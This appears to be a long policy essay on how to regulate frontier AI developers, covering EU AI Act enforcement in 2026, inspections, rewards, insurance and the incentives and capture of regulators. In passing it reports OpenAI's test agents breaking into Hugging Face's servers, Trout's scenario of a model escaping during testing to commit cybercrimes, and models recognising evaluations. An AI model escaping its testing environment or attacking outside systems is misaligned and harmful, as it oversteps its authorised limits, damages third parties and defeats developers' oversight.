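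A developer that skips a safety test to release sooner gains from the violation, as a polluting factory does, so inspections without a serious penalty would probably change little. Poor monitoring of agents may be more like a dangerous machine that a factory owner already has reason to fix. A developer has its own reasons to know what its agents are doing, so an inspector who finds a gap could prompt a quick repair.

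An agency that supervises a handful of developers can visit all of them, but it still has to choose which logs, training runs and safeguards to examine. The Gujarat study suggests it should mostly follow its suspicions. But Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted. An AI agency will probably start with even less knowledge, so it should choose some of its checks at random to find problems it hasn't thought of. Neither study can show whether inspections prevent rare disasters, since both measured things that happen all the time.

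### The European Commission's powers since August 2026

The EU has the strongest penalties now in force for frontier developers. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission has been able to fine them only since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. The Commission's AI Office enforces these duties. Its main powers are to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By early December the Commission had publicly used only its power to request documents.

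| Power | What the Commission can do | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Demand documents and answers | Two sets of requests in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November |
| Evaluation | Test a model itself | None announced |
| Market restriction | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None announced |
| Fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None announced |

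Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests sent in August. The Commission sent one set to developers of the most advanced models, asking about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters.

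Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information", which leaves their legal force a little unclear. Mondaq calls information requests legally binding. It also explains that a company need not answer a "simple" request from the AI Office about AI systems, as opposed to models, but can be fined for a misleading answer.

Asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier publicly raised the most severe sanction, saying that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it can examine models itself. Until these are ready, it may struggle to use its power to evaluate models without a developer's help.

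In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Constantin's account of that story in *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the AI Office had judged them insufficient. "Investigating" probably overstates how far the case had gone. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in November that enforcement always begins with information requests and that investigations were also possible.

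Virkkunen had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which ones happened in Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed since, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 2 December the Commission also sent Google, Apple and Meta requests about "nudification" apps. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), those requests fell under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so they did not use the AI Act's powers.

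Europe's fine may be large enough to deter, but the chance of detection looks low. Virkkunen told ECO and other Portuguese newspapers that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and did not have a complete picture. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. Mätzler mentions that the AI Office has opened complaint and whistleblower tools. These could help it learn of violations that the developer knows about, but they won't help much with incidents that nobody inside the company has noticed.

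The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests that fines come slowly. Since April 2023 it has opened more than a dozen cases and reached preliminary findings of a violation 20 times, but it has fined only three companies, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It fined X €120 million, Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million. Some of the other cases have run for years. The Commission says that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. It recently closed one case after Meta agreed to make changes, which is how Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid should work. Still, a fine deters a company less if the company may not have to pay it for years. If the company in the earlier example discounts future costs by 15% a year and expects to pay in three years, the chance of punishment needed to deter it rises from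 9% to 14%.

The AI Act may not cover the incidents that prompted the Commission's questions. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the developers' tests. But the exemption does not extend to testing in real-world conditions. The Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents entered Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI could reply that it never meant to test anything there. Even if the Commission won that argument, withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop its developer from running it internally in California.

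## Rewards for safer developers

A fine gives a developer no reason to do more than the rules require. An agency that could recognise the safer developers might offer them something they want, such as a quicker decision on their next model. But while the agency can impose a fine with evidence of a single violation, to give a reward it has to judge how safe a company is overall, and developers that only look safe will want the reward just as much.

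### Why a clean record proves little

Catastrophes are too rare for an agency to compare developers by counting their accidents. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and a careless one has a 2% chance. The careful developer then has a 95% chance of going ten years without one, and the careless developer has an 82% chance. If an agency initially thought a developer was equally likely to be careful or careless, ten years without a catastrophe would raise its estimate of the chance that the developer is careful to only 54%.

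Agencies therefore score things they can observe more often. They can check whether a company has procedures such as staff training and emergency plans, but the company may not follow them. They can test models, but developers can train for the tests, and models may recognise them. Near misses are more closely related to accidents, but companies count their own. If an agency rewarded low counts, OpenAI, which searched its old agent logs after the Hugging Face attack, would rank below a competitor that had never searched its logs. It would be better to reward prompt and complete reporting, and to have inspectors check a sample of the logs for unreported incidents.

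### How a reward can make a developer less safe

Even an accurate score can do damage if it covers only part of the work. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), which deals with employees who have several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, the teachers may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

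Suppose a developer has 100 safety engineers. Some make its public models resist jailbreaks, which the agency can test. The rest monitor agents inside the company, which the agency can't observe. Each team prevents yearly harm of $10 million times the square root of its size, so each added engineer prevents less harm than the one before. If the developer gains equally from both kinds of work, it splits the engineers evenly. The agency then offers a reward that triples what the developer gains from resisting jailbreaks. The developer moves engineers to the jailbreak team until one more would be worth the same to it on either team, which leaves 90 working on jailbreaks and 10 on monitoring.

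| | Engineers on jailbreaks | Engineers on monitoring | Harm prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward | 50 | 50 | $141 million |
| Reward for resisting jailbreaks | 90 | 10 | $126 million |

The jailbreak team prevents a third more harm, so the agency's test results improve, but the total harm prevented falls by about a tenth. To make up the loss at the same split, the developer would have to hire 25 more engineers. The reward therefore helps only if it makes the developer expand its safety staff by more than a quarter, or if work on jailbreaks also improves the monitoring.

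Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer should offer weak rewards, or none, for measurable work when other important work is hard to measure. An AI agency could also set a minimum for the work it can't score, for example by requiring developers to monitor all their internal agents, and send inspectors to check. A developer then couldn't neglect monitoring to improve its jailbreak results.

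### Judging developers against each other

An agency also has to decide what counts as a good score. The economist Andrei Shleifer addressed a similar problem in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). A regulator that sets prices for a local monopoly, such as an electricity company, doesn't know how cheaply the company could operate. Shleifer proposed basing each company's price on the average costs of similar companies elsewhere. A company's own costs then don't affect its price, so it keeps whatever it saves and has a strong reason to cut costs.

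An agency could compare safety in the same way. Suppose four developers have 2, 3, 4 and 7 serious incidents per million agent runs, and inspectors have confirmed the figures. The agency pays each developer $10 million for every incident by which its rate is below the average of the other three, and charges it $10 million for every incident above. The best developer receives $26.7 million and the next $13.3 million. The third breaks even and the worst pays $40 million. The payments cancel out, so the scheme costs taxpayers nothing. If a new hacking method adds three incidents to every developer's rate, the payments stay the same, so no developer loses money because of bad luck that hit the whole industry.

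With only four developers, though, each one makes up a third of the average against which each of the others is measured. If the developer with seven incidents had more because it does more cybersecurity research, its competitors would collect money for a difference in business, not in safety. Shleifer's answer was to adjust statistically for such differences, but four companies provide too little data for that. The developers could also easily agree, perhaps without saying so, to spend little on safety. And because they train similar models with similar methods, they may all miss the same danger, which a comparison between them can't reveal.

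The scheme also penalises a developer for helping its competitors. If the best developer shares a technique that prevents one incident per million runs at each of the others, its reward falls by $10 million. That may not matter much when comparing electricity costs, but safety research is valuable partly because others can use it. An agency could pay separately for published research, or use the comparison only to decide whom to inspect, so that little money depends on it.

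### What an agency can offer

The most valuable reward may be a faster review. The developer in the earlier example earns $12.9 million a day from its new model, so cutting a 30-day review to ten days is worth about $258 million to it. The agency spends nothing on this reward and has less work to do. But the developer's record comes from its old models, and the new one may be able to do things they couldn't. It would be safer to shorten the checks on the company's procedures and keep the full tests of the model.

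A regulator could also reward safer developers with fewer inspections, and the nuclear industry provides a useful example of how to limit that reward. The NRC put 85 of the 94 American reactors in its highest performance category for 2024, according to Nuclear News' *Annual NRC assessments issued to U.S. nuclear plants* (2025). Even these reactors each get thousands of hours of inspection under the "baseline" programme.

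Legislators could also protect a certified developer from some lawsuits (a later section covers the weight of an audit in California's courts). This would weaken the developer's reason to deal with dangers that the certificate doesn't cover. In the liability example at the start, the safety measure saved the developer $50 million a year when it had a 50% chance of escaping a suit. If legal protection raises that chance to 90%, the same measure saves only $10 million a year.

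Public ratings rely on customers to reward safer developers, so they probably work best for harm to the customers themselves. Buyers have some reason to pay for a product that won't hurt them, but much less to pay for one that won't hurt strangers. Cristian Trout, a researcher at a company that insures AI, makes this distinction in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). A bank choosing a coding assistant may care whether it introduces bugs, but care little whether the developer's experimental agents attack someone else. A government can take strangers into account when it buys AI, so its contracts could fill part of this gap. But officials who want a particular model for urgent work may be tempted to overlook its developer's faults.

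### Workplaces that earn an exemption from inspection

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has tried rewarding safe workplaces on a large scale. Since 1982 its Voluntary Protection Programs have exempted workplaces with exemplary safety systems from routine inspections, though inspectors still come after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. To qualify, a workplace needs injury rates below its industry's average and must pass an on-site review, which usually takes three to five OSHA staff about four days. At the highest level, the next review may be five years away. Between reviews, the workplace reports its own injury figures.

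The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the programme in *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009). Membership had grown from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008, partly because OSHA was pushing to expand it. Between January 2003 and August 2008, workers died at 30 of the member workplaces. OSHA's rules required its regional offices to consider after each death whether the workplace should stay in the programme, but GAO found no record in the programme's files that they had done so. Some of these workplaces had safety violations related to the deaths, including one with seven serious violations. Several stayed in the programme although they no longer qualified.

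The Labor Department's inspector general found similar problems. According to Safety+Health's *OSHA's VPP controls are insufficient*, 13% of participants had stayed in the programme despite above-average injury rates or citations for violations. The trade magazine ISHN reported that the auditors chose a sample by judgment and found that 60% of the injury rates workplaces had reported differed by more than half from the underlying documents. Because the sample wasn't random, the figure for the whole programme could be much lower. OSHA replied that most members had exemplary safety systems, which is consistent with the 13% figure. In 2017, after a complaint about the death of a contract worker, the inspector general criticised the programme again in *VPP Processes Need to be Improved*.

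Nobody has shown whether the programme makes workplaces safer. Members have low injury rates, but they needed low rates to get in. OSHA paid a consulting firm to study the programme's effect, and GAO judged the result unreliable because the study was badly designed and few workplaces responded. OSHA's staff were nevertheless "committed to the belief" that the programme worked at every participant's workplace, according to OSHA's own review (2011). The Californian study of random inspections suggests that the exemption may do some harm, since injuries fell at the firms that inspectors visited. The harm would be smaller at workplaces that really are exemplary.

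An AI agency could check its few developers far more often, but it would still need a rule for removing a developer from the rewards program and officials willing to use it. If the reward is an end to inspections, the agency also loses its best way of finding out that a developer no longer deserves the reward.

### Peer review at nuclear plants

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. They realised that the public would hold all of them responsible for an accident at any one plant. Every company licensed to run a commercial nuclear plant belongs to INPO. INPO's own chapter in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* puts its yearly budget at about $110 million and its staff at about 375. Operators lend some of these staff for 18 to 24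 months, and INPO expected the industry to send another 650 people for short assignments in 2025.

INPO's teams evaluate each plant about every two years against standards that often go beyond federal rules, and give the operator a written report and a numerical score. Weaker plants get more visits and help, while the strongest get only routine attention. If an operator doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive can go to the operator's chief executive and then to its board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the operator's membership. Trout describes a case in which INPO got a plant owner's chief executive dismissed by passing damaging information to the NRC.

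The results also affect what operators pay for insurance. INPO sends its reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL provides essentially all the property insurance for American nuclear utilities, according to Captive International's *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed* (2024). An operator must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, so losing its membership would probably threaten its insurance too.

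American plants have become more reliable since 1979, and INPO reports that workers' radiation doses and accident rates are near record lows. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry*, published by the industry's trade association, NEI, uses the NRC's data to claim that better performance cut the risk at a range of representative plants by a factor of three to seven. These figures don't show how much INPO contributed, because regulators also became stricter after Three Mile Island and operators earn more when their reactors don't shut down unexpectedly. Peer review can also miss a serious danger. Davis-Besse's owner was an INPO member while acid was eating through the plant's reactor lid.

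INPO keeps its reports on nuclear plants confidential because it believes that workers would otherwise stop talking frankly. The public therefore can't use its scores to compare plants. An AI agency would also have to choose between publishing ratings for customers and keeping reviews confidential so that engineers will admit mistakes.

Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers share a reputation, and there are few enough of them to run a similar institute. But they compete much harder, and an OpenAI engineer on loan to a team reviewing Anthropic could learn secrets worth billions of dollars. NEIL's insurance would also work differently in AI. A meltdown wrecks the operator's own plant, so even an insurer that covers only the plant has good reason to prevent one. But an AI agent that breaks into another company's servers doesn't damage its developer's property, so an insurer would have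 the same reason to prevent the attack only if it covered harm to outsiders.

### When insurers would make developers safer

Insurance can make a company less careful, because somebody else pays for its accidents. Economists call this moral hazard. An insurer can counter it by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout finds that these efforts reduce harm by more than moral hazard increases it only if companies were taking too little care before they were insured, and the insurer has both the means and a reason to make them more careful.

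Trout thinks frontier AI clearly meets the first condition, because the developers couldn't pay for the worst disasters, they are racing for customers, and their founders tend to be overconfident. One accident he listed that insurers might help prevent is a model escaping to other servers during testing and committing several major cybercrimes. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents did something similar, and Hugging Face was the victim.

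The second condition depends on the insurance market and the law. An insurer puts more effort into a few large customers than into thousands of small ones. If one accident could ruin the insurer, it can't just wait for accident statistics. Competition can reduce insurers' effort, because a rival may win a customer that the first insurer has paid to make safer. Nearly all the prominent successes involve mutuals, whose owners benefit directly from fewer accidents.

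Liability law matters because an insurer can also save money by helping its customer avoid paying victims. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry, so an insurer that covers the whole industry may prefer to keep standards low. Trout therefore favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was no more careless than its competitors.

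He compares two laws that would make insurance compulsory.

| | The law Trout rejects | The law Trout favours |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few frontier developers |
| Harm covered | Many kinds; insurers may exclude catastrophes | Named catastrophes, with no exclusions for them |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but not a developer's own subsidiary |
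| Likely result | Insurers wait for accident data, and the largest developers insure themselves | One specialised insurer studies and reduces the risk |

He concludes that insurance could make frontier developers considerably safer, but only if governments intervene carefully. Insurers told him they might cover a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic harm for an annual premium of about 6% to 10% of that amount. He expects the market to fail for cover above $500 million. He proposes that governments encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies set up a joint pool if the developers don't.

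At a premium of 10%, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $200 million a year. If the insurer took a fifth off the price for good safety practices, the developer would save $40 million, less than a third of the $129 million that the company in the earlier example gained by skipping a test. If the law forbade developers to operate without insurance, the insurer could have much more influence by refusing cover, which would give a private company almost the power of a licensing agency. The insurer would pay the same whether an accident did $2 billion of damage or $100 billion, so it would have no financial reason to care which. Trout doubts that a higher limit would lead to much more care, but he offers no measurements.

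Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who have studied cyber insurance, raise the most serious objection, which is that insurers would struggle to tell which developers are riskier. Trout concedes that this will be hard but answers that insurers could still require particular precautions, just as cyber insurers require a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could also charge by the size of a developer's operations, which would encourage the developer to run fewer agents but not to run each one more carefully.

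The field evidence fits Trout's focus on catastrophes. The studies he cites found that insurance reduced harm from oil spills and leaking storage tanks, but did little to reduce routine pollution and sometimes made it worse. Insurers have also suffered ruinous losses from dangers they hadn't thought of, such as the attacks of 11 September 2001. Trout would require an AI insurer to search systematically for new threats, though he accepts that neither markets nor governments foresaw those attacks.

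## Blame, budgets and conflicting missions inside the regulator

An official who misjudges a developer doesn't lose her own money, as an insurer would, but she may have to defend the decision before a legislative committee, and her agency may lose funds or staff over it. These risks can push her away from the decision that is best for the public, even if no company has lobbied her or offered her a job. The next section covers lobbying and job offers.

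### Why officials fear one mistake more than the other

When an agency approves a harmful drug, the victims can be identified, their families can testify, and journalists can find out who signed the approval. People also die when an agency refuses or delays a good drug, but hardly any of them know that the drug would have saved them. Seidman, in *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977), argued that Congress gives far more weight to the victims it can see. He quotes Alexander Schmidt, then head of the FDA, who said that hearings to criticise approvals had become too frequent to count. Schmidt's staff could not find one hearing in the agency's history about a failure to approve a drug.

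Officials do sometimes get credit for a refusal. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, kept the sedative thalidomide off the American market because she thought its maker had not tested it enough, and President Kennedy gave her a medal. But people learned she was right only because other countries had approved the drug, and it caused severe deformities in thousands of babies there.

The scandal helped bring about the 1962 drug amendments, which required companies to prove that a new drug works. Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, estimated what this cost consumers. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman built a statistical model that explained the earlier numbers mainly by the size of the drug market, and used it to project that about 41 drugs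 a year would have appeared in the later period under the old law. He therefore attributed the whole fall to the amendments.

Losing those drugs would have done no harm if they were useless. Peltzman reasoned that if exaggerated advertising had fooled doctors before 1962, they would have prescribed less of a new drug once they knew it better. But demand hardly fell over four years. He valued the lost innovation at $300 million to $400 million a year and the higher prices from weaker competition at $50 million, while consumers saved at most roughly $100 million on ineffective drugs. The net loss was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on all drug purchases. These figures leave out drug safety, which he analyzed separately and more speculatively.

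The FDA disputed nearly all of this at Senate hearings in 1973. It pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962, which Peltzman's model already allowed for, and that the number of important new drugs had held steady for 22 years. Peltzman answered that the FDA's criteria for importance were subjective. The agency also claimed that Americans were not missing any valuable drug sold abroad, but the head of its drug bureau retracted this a year later. By then the pharmacologist William Wardell had compared the drugs available in Britain and the United States one by one. The FDA had approved no new cardiovascular drugs from 1968 to 1972, when a single official who distrusted drug companies could block them. Practolol, a heart drug sold in Britain but not in the United States, was a less convincing example for critics, because it later damaged some patients' eyes and its maker withdrew it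 from general use.

The weakest step in Peltzman's argument is the assumption that doctors learn from experience. A doctor with a few dozen patients can't easily tell whether a drug works, which is why regulators ask for controlled trials. Steady demand may therefore only show that doctors never found out whether the drugs worked. Seidman reports that an economist working for a government review panel thought the evidence allowed no firm judgment on whether consumers gained or lost overall. The fall in new drugs is much better established than the harm it did.

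### How blame moves the approval threshold

In the licensing example, approving a model was worthwhile only if its chance of being dangerous was below about 1%, because the harm from a dangerous model was 100 times the benefit of a safe one. If an official is blamed only a tenth as much, per unit of loss, for refusing a safe model as for approving a harmful one, she counts the benefit at a tenth of its value. Her threshold then falls to 0.1/(0.1 + 100), or about 0.1%. If her political superiors instead weight lost benefits five times as heavily as harm, the threshold rises to 5/(5 + 100), or about 5%.

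| What the official weighs | Highest acceptable chance of danger | Model that passed the good test (0.45%) | Model that passed the weak test (1.34%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit and harm equally | 1% | Approve | Refuse |
| Lost benefit at a tenth | 0.1% | Refuse | Refuse |
| Lost benefit at five times | 5% | Approve | Approve |

The cautious official refuses all 1,000 applications, and the public loses the net gain of 482 units that the good test made possible. She would approve a model only after a test that catches about 96% of dangerous ones, compared with 56% for an official who weighs both errors equally. Her caution has one advantage, but only if somebody can build that better test. As Carpenter and Ezell note, a regulator with a stricter standard than the company's own gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would.

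The lenient official approves models that pass a test catching only 40% of dangerous ones, which leaves the public with a net loss of 318 units instead of a gain. If each day of review takes a day from a model's 180-day life, as in the licensing section, she would also rather approve every model untested than wait more than about 45 days for the good test.

### Whose complaints officials hear

Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter explained the FDA's behaviour by its concern for its reputation in *Reputation and Power* (2010). The agency's influence depends on whether doctors, scientists, politicians and companies think it competent and protective of patients. Officials can end a delay whenever they like, but withdrawing an approval draws attention to their own mistake, so they have a reason to wait for more evidence. The same concern for reputation can speed them up. In October 1988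 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs. The protest made the patients who stood to lose from delay visible, and the agency soon made it easier to approve drugs for life-threatening diseases.

*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver, 2007) shows that a regulator can also become too generous because she wants to avoid criticism. In the paper's model, an official must choose between a tough and a generous decision on an electricity company's prices. The right choice depends on the company's costs, which only the company knows for certain. The company threatens to publicise her mistake if she is tough when its costs have risen, but keeps quiet if she is generous when they have fallen. Able officials make few mistakes and don't mind the attention. Less able ones know that only their tough mistakes will come out, so they are sometimes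 generous even when their evidence favours a tough decision. They can't do this every time, because future employers would then take a tough decision as proof of ability, and less able officials would gain by making one.

Leaver tested this on American state utility commissions. In her model, officials with longer terms worry less about their next job, so they should be readier to open a price review when a company's costs are falling. If companies were instead bribing regulators, and found it cheaper to bribe those who stay for years, longer terms should mean fewer such reviews. The data fit her model better. Where operating costs were lowest, extending terms from five years to six was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the yearly chance of a review, with no difference where costs were highest. An extra year was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the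 average household. States that choose long terms may differ in other ways, which Leaver tried to correct for statistically.

Officials try to avoid the mistakes that someone is likely to publicise, which explains both the FDA's caution and the utility commissions' generosity. Injured patients and their families publicise the FDA's bad approvals, while electricity companies publicise commission decisions that are tough on them.

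### Which way an AI regulator would lean

Events in 2026 provide evidence for both biases. The Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5 over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor, which looks like fear of being blamed for a dangerous release. California's lawsuit against OpenAI and the proposals for emergency shutdown powers suggest that politicians would go after an agency that had approved the wrong model. On the other hand, the White House postponed its executive order over worries about competitiveness and then cut the review period from 90 days to 30, and Commerce lifted its controls on Fable after 18 days. Political appointees made these decisions, which are therefore a limited guide to what career officials in a licensing agency would do.

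At first, leniency seems the more likely bias. Patients don't miss a drug they have never heard of, but Anthropic's customers noticed within hours that Fable was gone, and the company published the exact time the government's letter arrived. Any developer an agency refused could complain just as loudly. The harm from a wrongful approval may be much harder to trace, since developers have disclosed some incidents weeks or months late. This resembles Leaver's case, in which the company decides which mistakes the public hears about.

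A disaster that killed many people would probably reverse the bias suddenly, as thalidomide did for drugs. The agency might then move from a threshold of 5% to one of 0.1% without spending much time near 1%. Measuring both wrongful approvals and wrongful refusals could help steady the threshold. A refused AI model still exists, so the agency could retest a sample of refused and approved models every year with better methods and publish how many of each it had misjudged. The results would help show whether developers are right to complain that it refuses harmless products.

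### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Deadlines also put pressure on officials. Under a 1992 law, American drug companies pay fees towards the FDA's reviews, and the agency promises to finish most of them by a deadline. The usual targets are ten months for an ordinary drug and six for a priority one, according to KFF Health News in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001, so the deadlines brought patients new drugs much sooner.

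Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that approvals had bunched in the weeks before the deadline. Drugs approved in the two months before it had 5.5 times the odds of the company later withdrawing them for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning, compared with drugs approved at other times. Withdrawals are rare, so the first estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

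FDA staff replied in the same journal that the study's data contained errors, and that they found no significant difference when they used the agency's own records. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected their data and maintained that the pattern held. The study also found fewer problems among drugs that took even longer to review than those approved near the deadline. Those drugs should have done at least as badly if the pattern arose because difficult drugs take longer to review and so end up near the deadline. According to Psychiatric Times, the researchers recommended relying more on staffing and less on deadlines to keep reviews quick.

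Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer could deploy its model if the agency missed the review deadline. An official who feared blame for that could send the developer a long list of recommendations on the last day, since the developer would generally have to carry them out before deployment. She would be less tempted to do this if the agency had enough staff to finish most reviews early.

### When one agency promotes and polices an industry

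From 1954 the US Atomic Energy Commission had to both develop civilian nuclear power and regulate its safety. In the mid-1960s it asked scientists to update a study of the worst reactor accidents. The updated estimates were much worse, and the Commission did not release the work until 1973. In small-scale tests around 1970, emergency cooling water failed to reach the simulated reactor core. The Commission issued interim rules and kept licensing plants, though some of its experts doubted that the cooling systems would work.

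Congress abolished the Commission in 1974. It gave licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to another agency. The NRC inherited much of the old Commission's staff. Five years later, after the accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission found that the old promotional attitude still influenced the NRC, despite its narrower mission.

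The Minerals Management Service, part of the Interior Department, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them and inspected their rigs. In the Gulf of Mexico it had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 facilities. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers, and oil ran into the Gulf for 87 days. The national commission that investigated the disaster concluded that revenue had come to dominate the agency's work. It also cited evidence that some employees' bonuses had depended on meeting deadlines for leasing or development approvals. The Interior Secretary, Ken Salazar, soon ordered that the agency be split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

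An agency with two missions resembles the employee with several tasks in Holmström and Milgrom's model, who may neglect the work that is harder to measure. The agency's managers can count leases and revenue every month, but they can't count the accidents that safety work prevented. The two cases are famous because something went wrong, so they can't show how often a double mission causes accidents. The Federal Aviation Administration had a duty to promote aviation until 1996, and American flying became far safer during the decades it had that duty. Airlines lose passengers after a crash, so promoting aviation and making it safe often called for the same decisions.

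### AI oversight in the Commerce Department

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the US House of Representatives, would give AI oversight to an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Secretary of Commerce would appoint. The department already employs some of the government's best AI testers at CAISI. But its job is also to help American companies sell their products, and since 2025 it has run a programme to promote exports of American AI. The Under Secretary might therefore want to suspend a leading model while the Secretary who appointed her was promoting its sale abroad.

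A commerce secretary has a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the industry, but he will probably have left office by the time one happens. If the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1%, a secretary who serves four years has a 96% chance of never facing one, while he has to deal with lost sales and angry chief executives every month. The bill's standard also gives him some discretion, because it treats a model's risk as acceptable if the anticipated benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. That is the right comparison in principle, and it matches the rule in the licensing example, but officials who promote exports are likely to estimate the benefits generously. They could also raise, but not lower, the computing and revenue thresholds that decide which companies the law covers.

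The NSA, which has the central role under the June order and Gottheimer's bill, has a different conflict. It defends government networks and also breaks into foreign ones, so if a model is exceptionally good at hacking, the agency would have to report the danger but might also want to use the model. An independent agency with only a safety mission would avoid both conflicts, but nothing would offset its fear of approving something unsafe. Congress came to think that the NRC had this problem, and in 2024 it passed a law requiring the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include licensing nuclear power efficiently, without unnecessarily limiting its use.

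The evidence supports taking the power to refuse or suspend a model away from officials who have to promote AI sales and giving it to a separate agency. The agency's statute should recognize wrongful refusal as a harm, so that the agency can't fulfill its mandate through caution alone. Leaver's findings suggest that the agency's head should have a long fixed term. A long term might protect a federal official less than a state commissioner, though, because the Supreme Court has let presidents dismiss the heads of some independent agencies at will.

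### Paying for the agency with fees or taxes

If taxes pay for the regulator, companies can't directly threaten its income, but legislators can. They may cut the budget after an unpopular decision, or simply not increase it as the work grows. The Minerals Management Service's budget did not keep up as drilling moved into deeper water. CAISI's budget of up to $10 million is small enough that a single committee unhappy with its decisions could seriously harm it.

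Fees from the industry can bring in much more. A 0.1% levy on annual revenue of $47 billion, the run rate Anthropic reported in May 2026, would raise $47 million from a single developer, nearly five times CAISI's budget. The developer in the earlier examples earns that much from its new model in under four days, so it might gladly pay for a quicker review. Drug companies made that bargain in 1992, and they still help negotiate the FDA's performance goals every five years. Fees can therefore bring back the pressure of deadlines.

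Whether a company can take its fees to another regulator matters even more. American banks have some choice of regulator, and the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the banks it supervised. Washington Mutual alone supplied 12% to 15% of its revenue. The office repeatedly found serious problems in the bank's lending but took little forceful action before the bank collapsed in September 2008. Congress later abolished the office. An AI regulator would collect fees from even fewer companies, so a law that let developers choose between a state and a federal regulator, each funded by its own fees, would repeat the mistake.

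The form of the fee also affects what the agency does. The economist William Niskanen argued that officials try to enlarge their budgets. A fee for every application would reward them for demanding unnecessary ones. A yearly levy on all frontier developers, which lawmakers set for several years at a time, would avoid this and give the agency a stable income whether it approved or refused a model. But if the levy were a share of revenue, the agency's income would still grow with the industry's sales, so a fixed total that the developers divide among themselves would be safer.

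## Capture by the regulated industry

An agency with secure funding and a single safety mission can still fall under the industry's influence. A fixed levy on all frontier developers would stop any one of them from threatening the agency's income, but its officials would still meet the same few companies every week, depend on them for most of their information and perhaps hope to work for them. Researchers have described four ways an industry can gain such influence, and each leaves different evidence.

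### Concentrated gains and scattered losses

Suppose, using invented figures, that a weak safety rule saves four AI developers $50 million a year each and costs 130 million American households $3 a year each in expected harm. The public loses $390 million a year in total, while the developers gain $200 million. But a developer can sensibly spend a few million dollars on lobbyists to keep the rule, whereas a household would lose more than $3 worth of time just reading it.

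The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that small groups with a lot at stake usually win contests over regulation, so industries tend to acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. They often prefer control over who may enter the market to a subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new companies to share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let in a single new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

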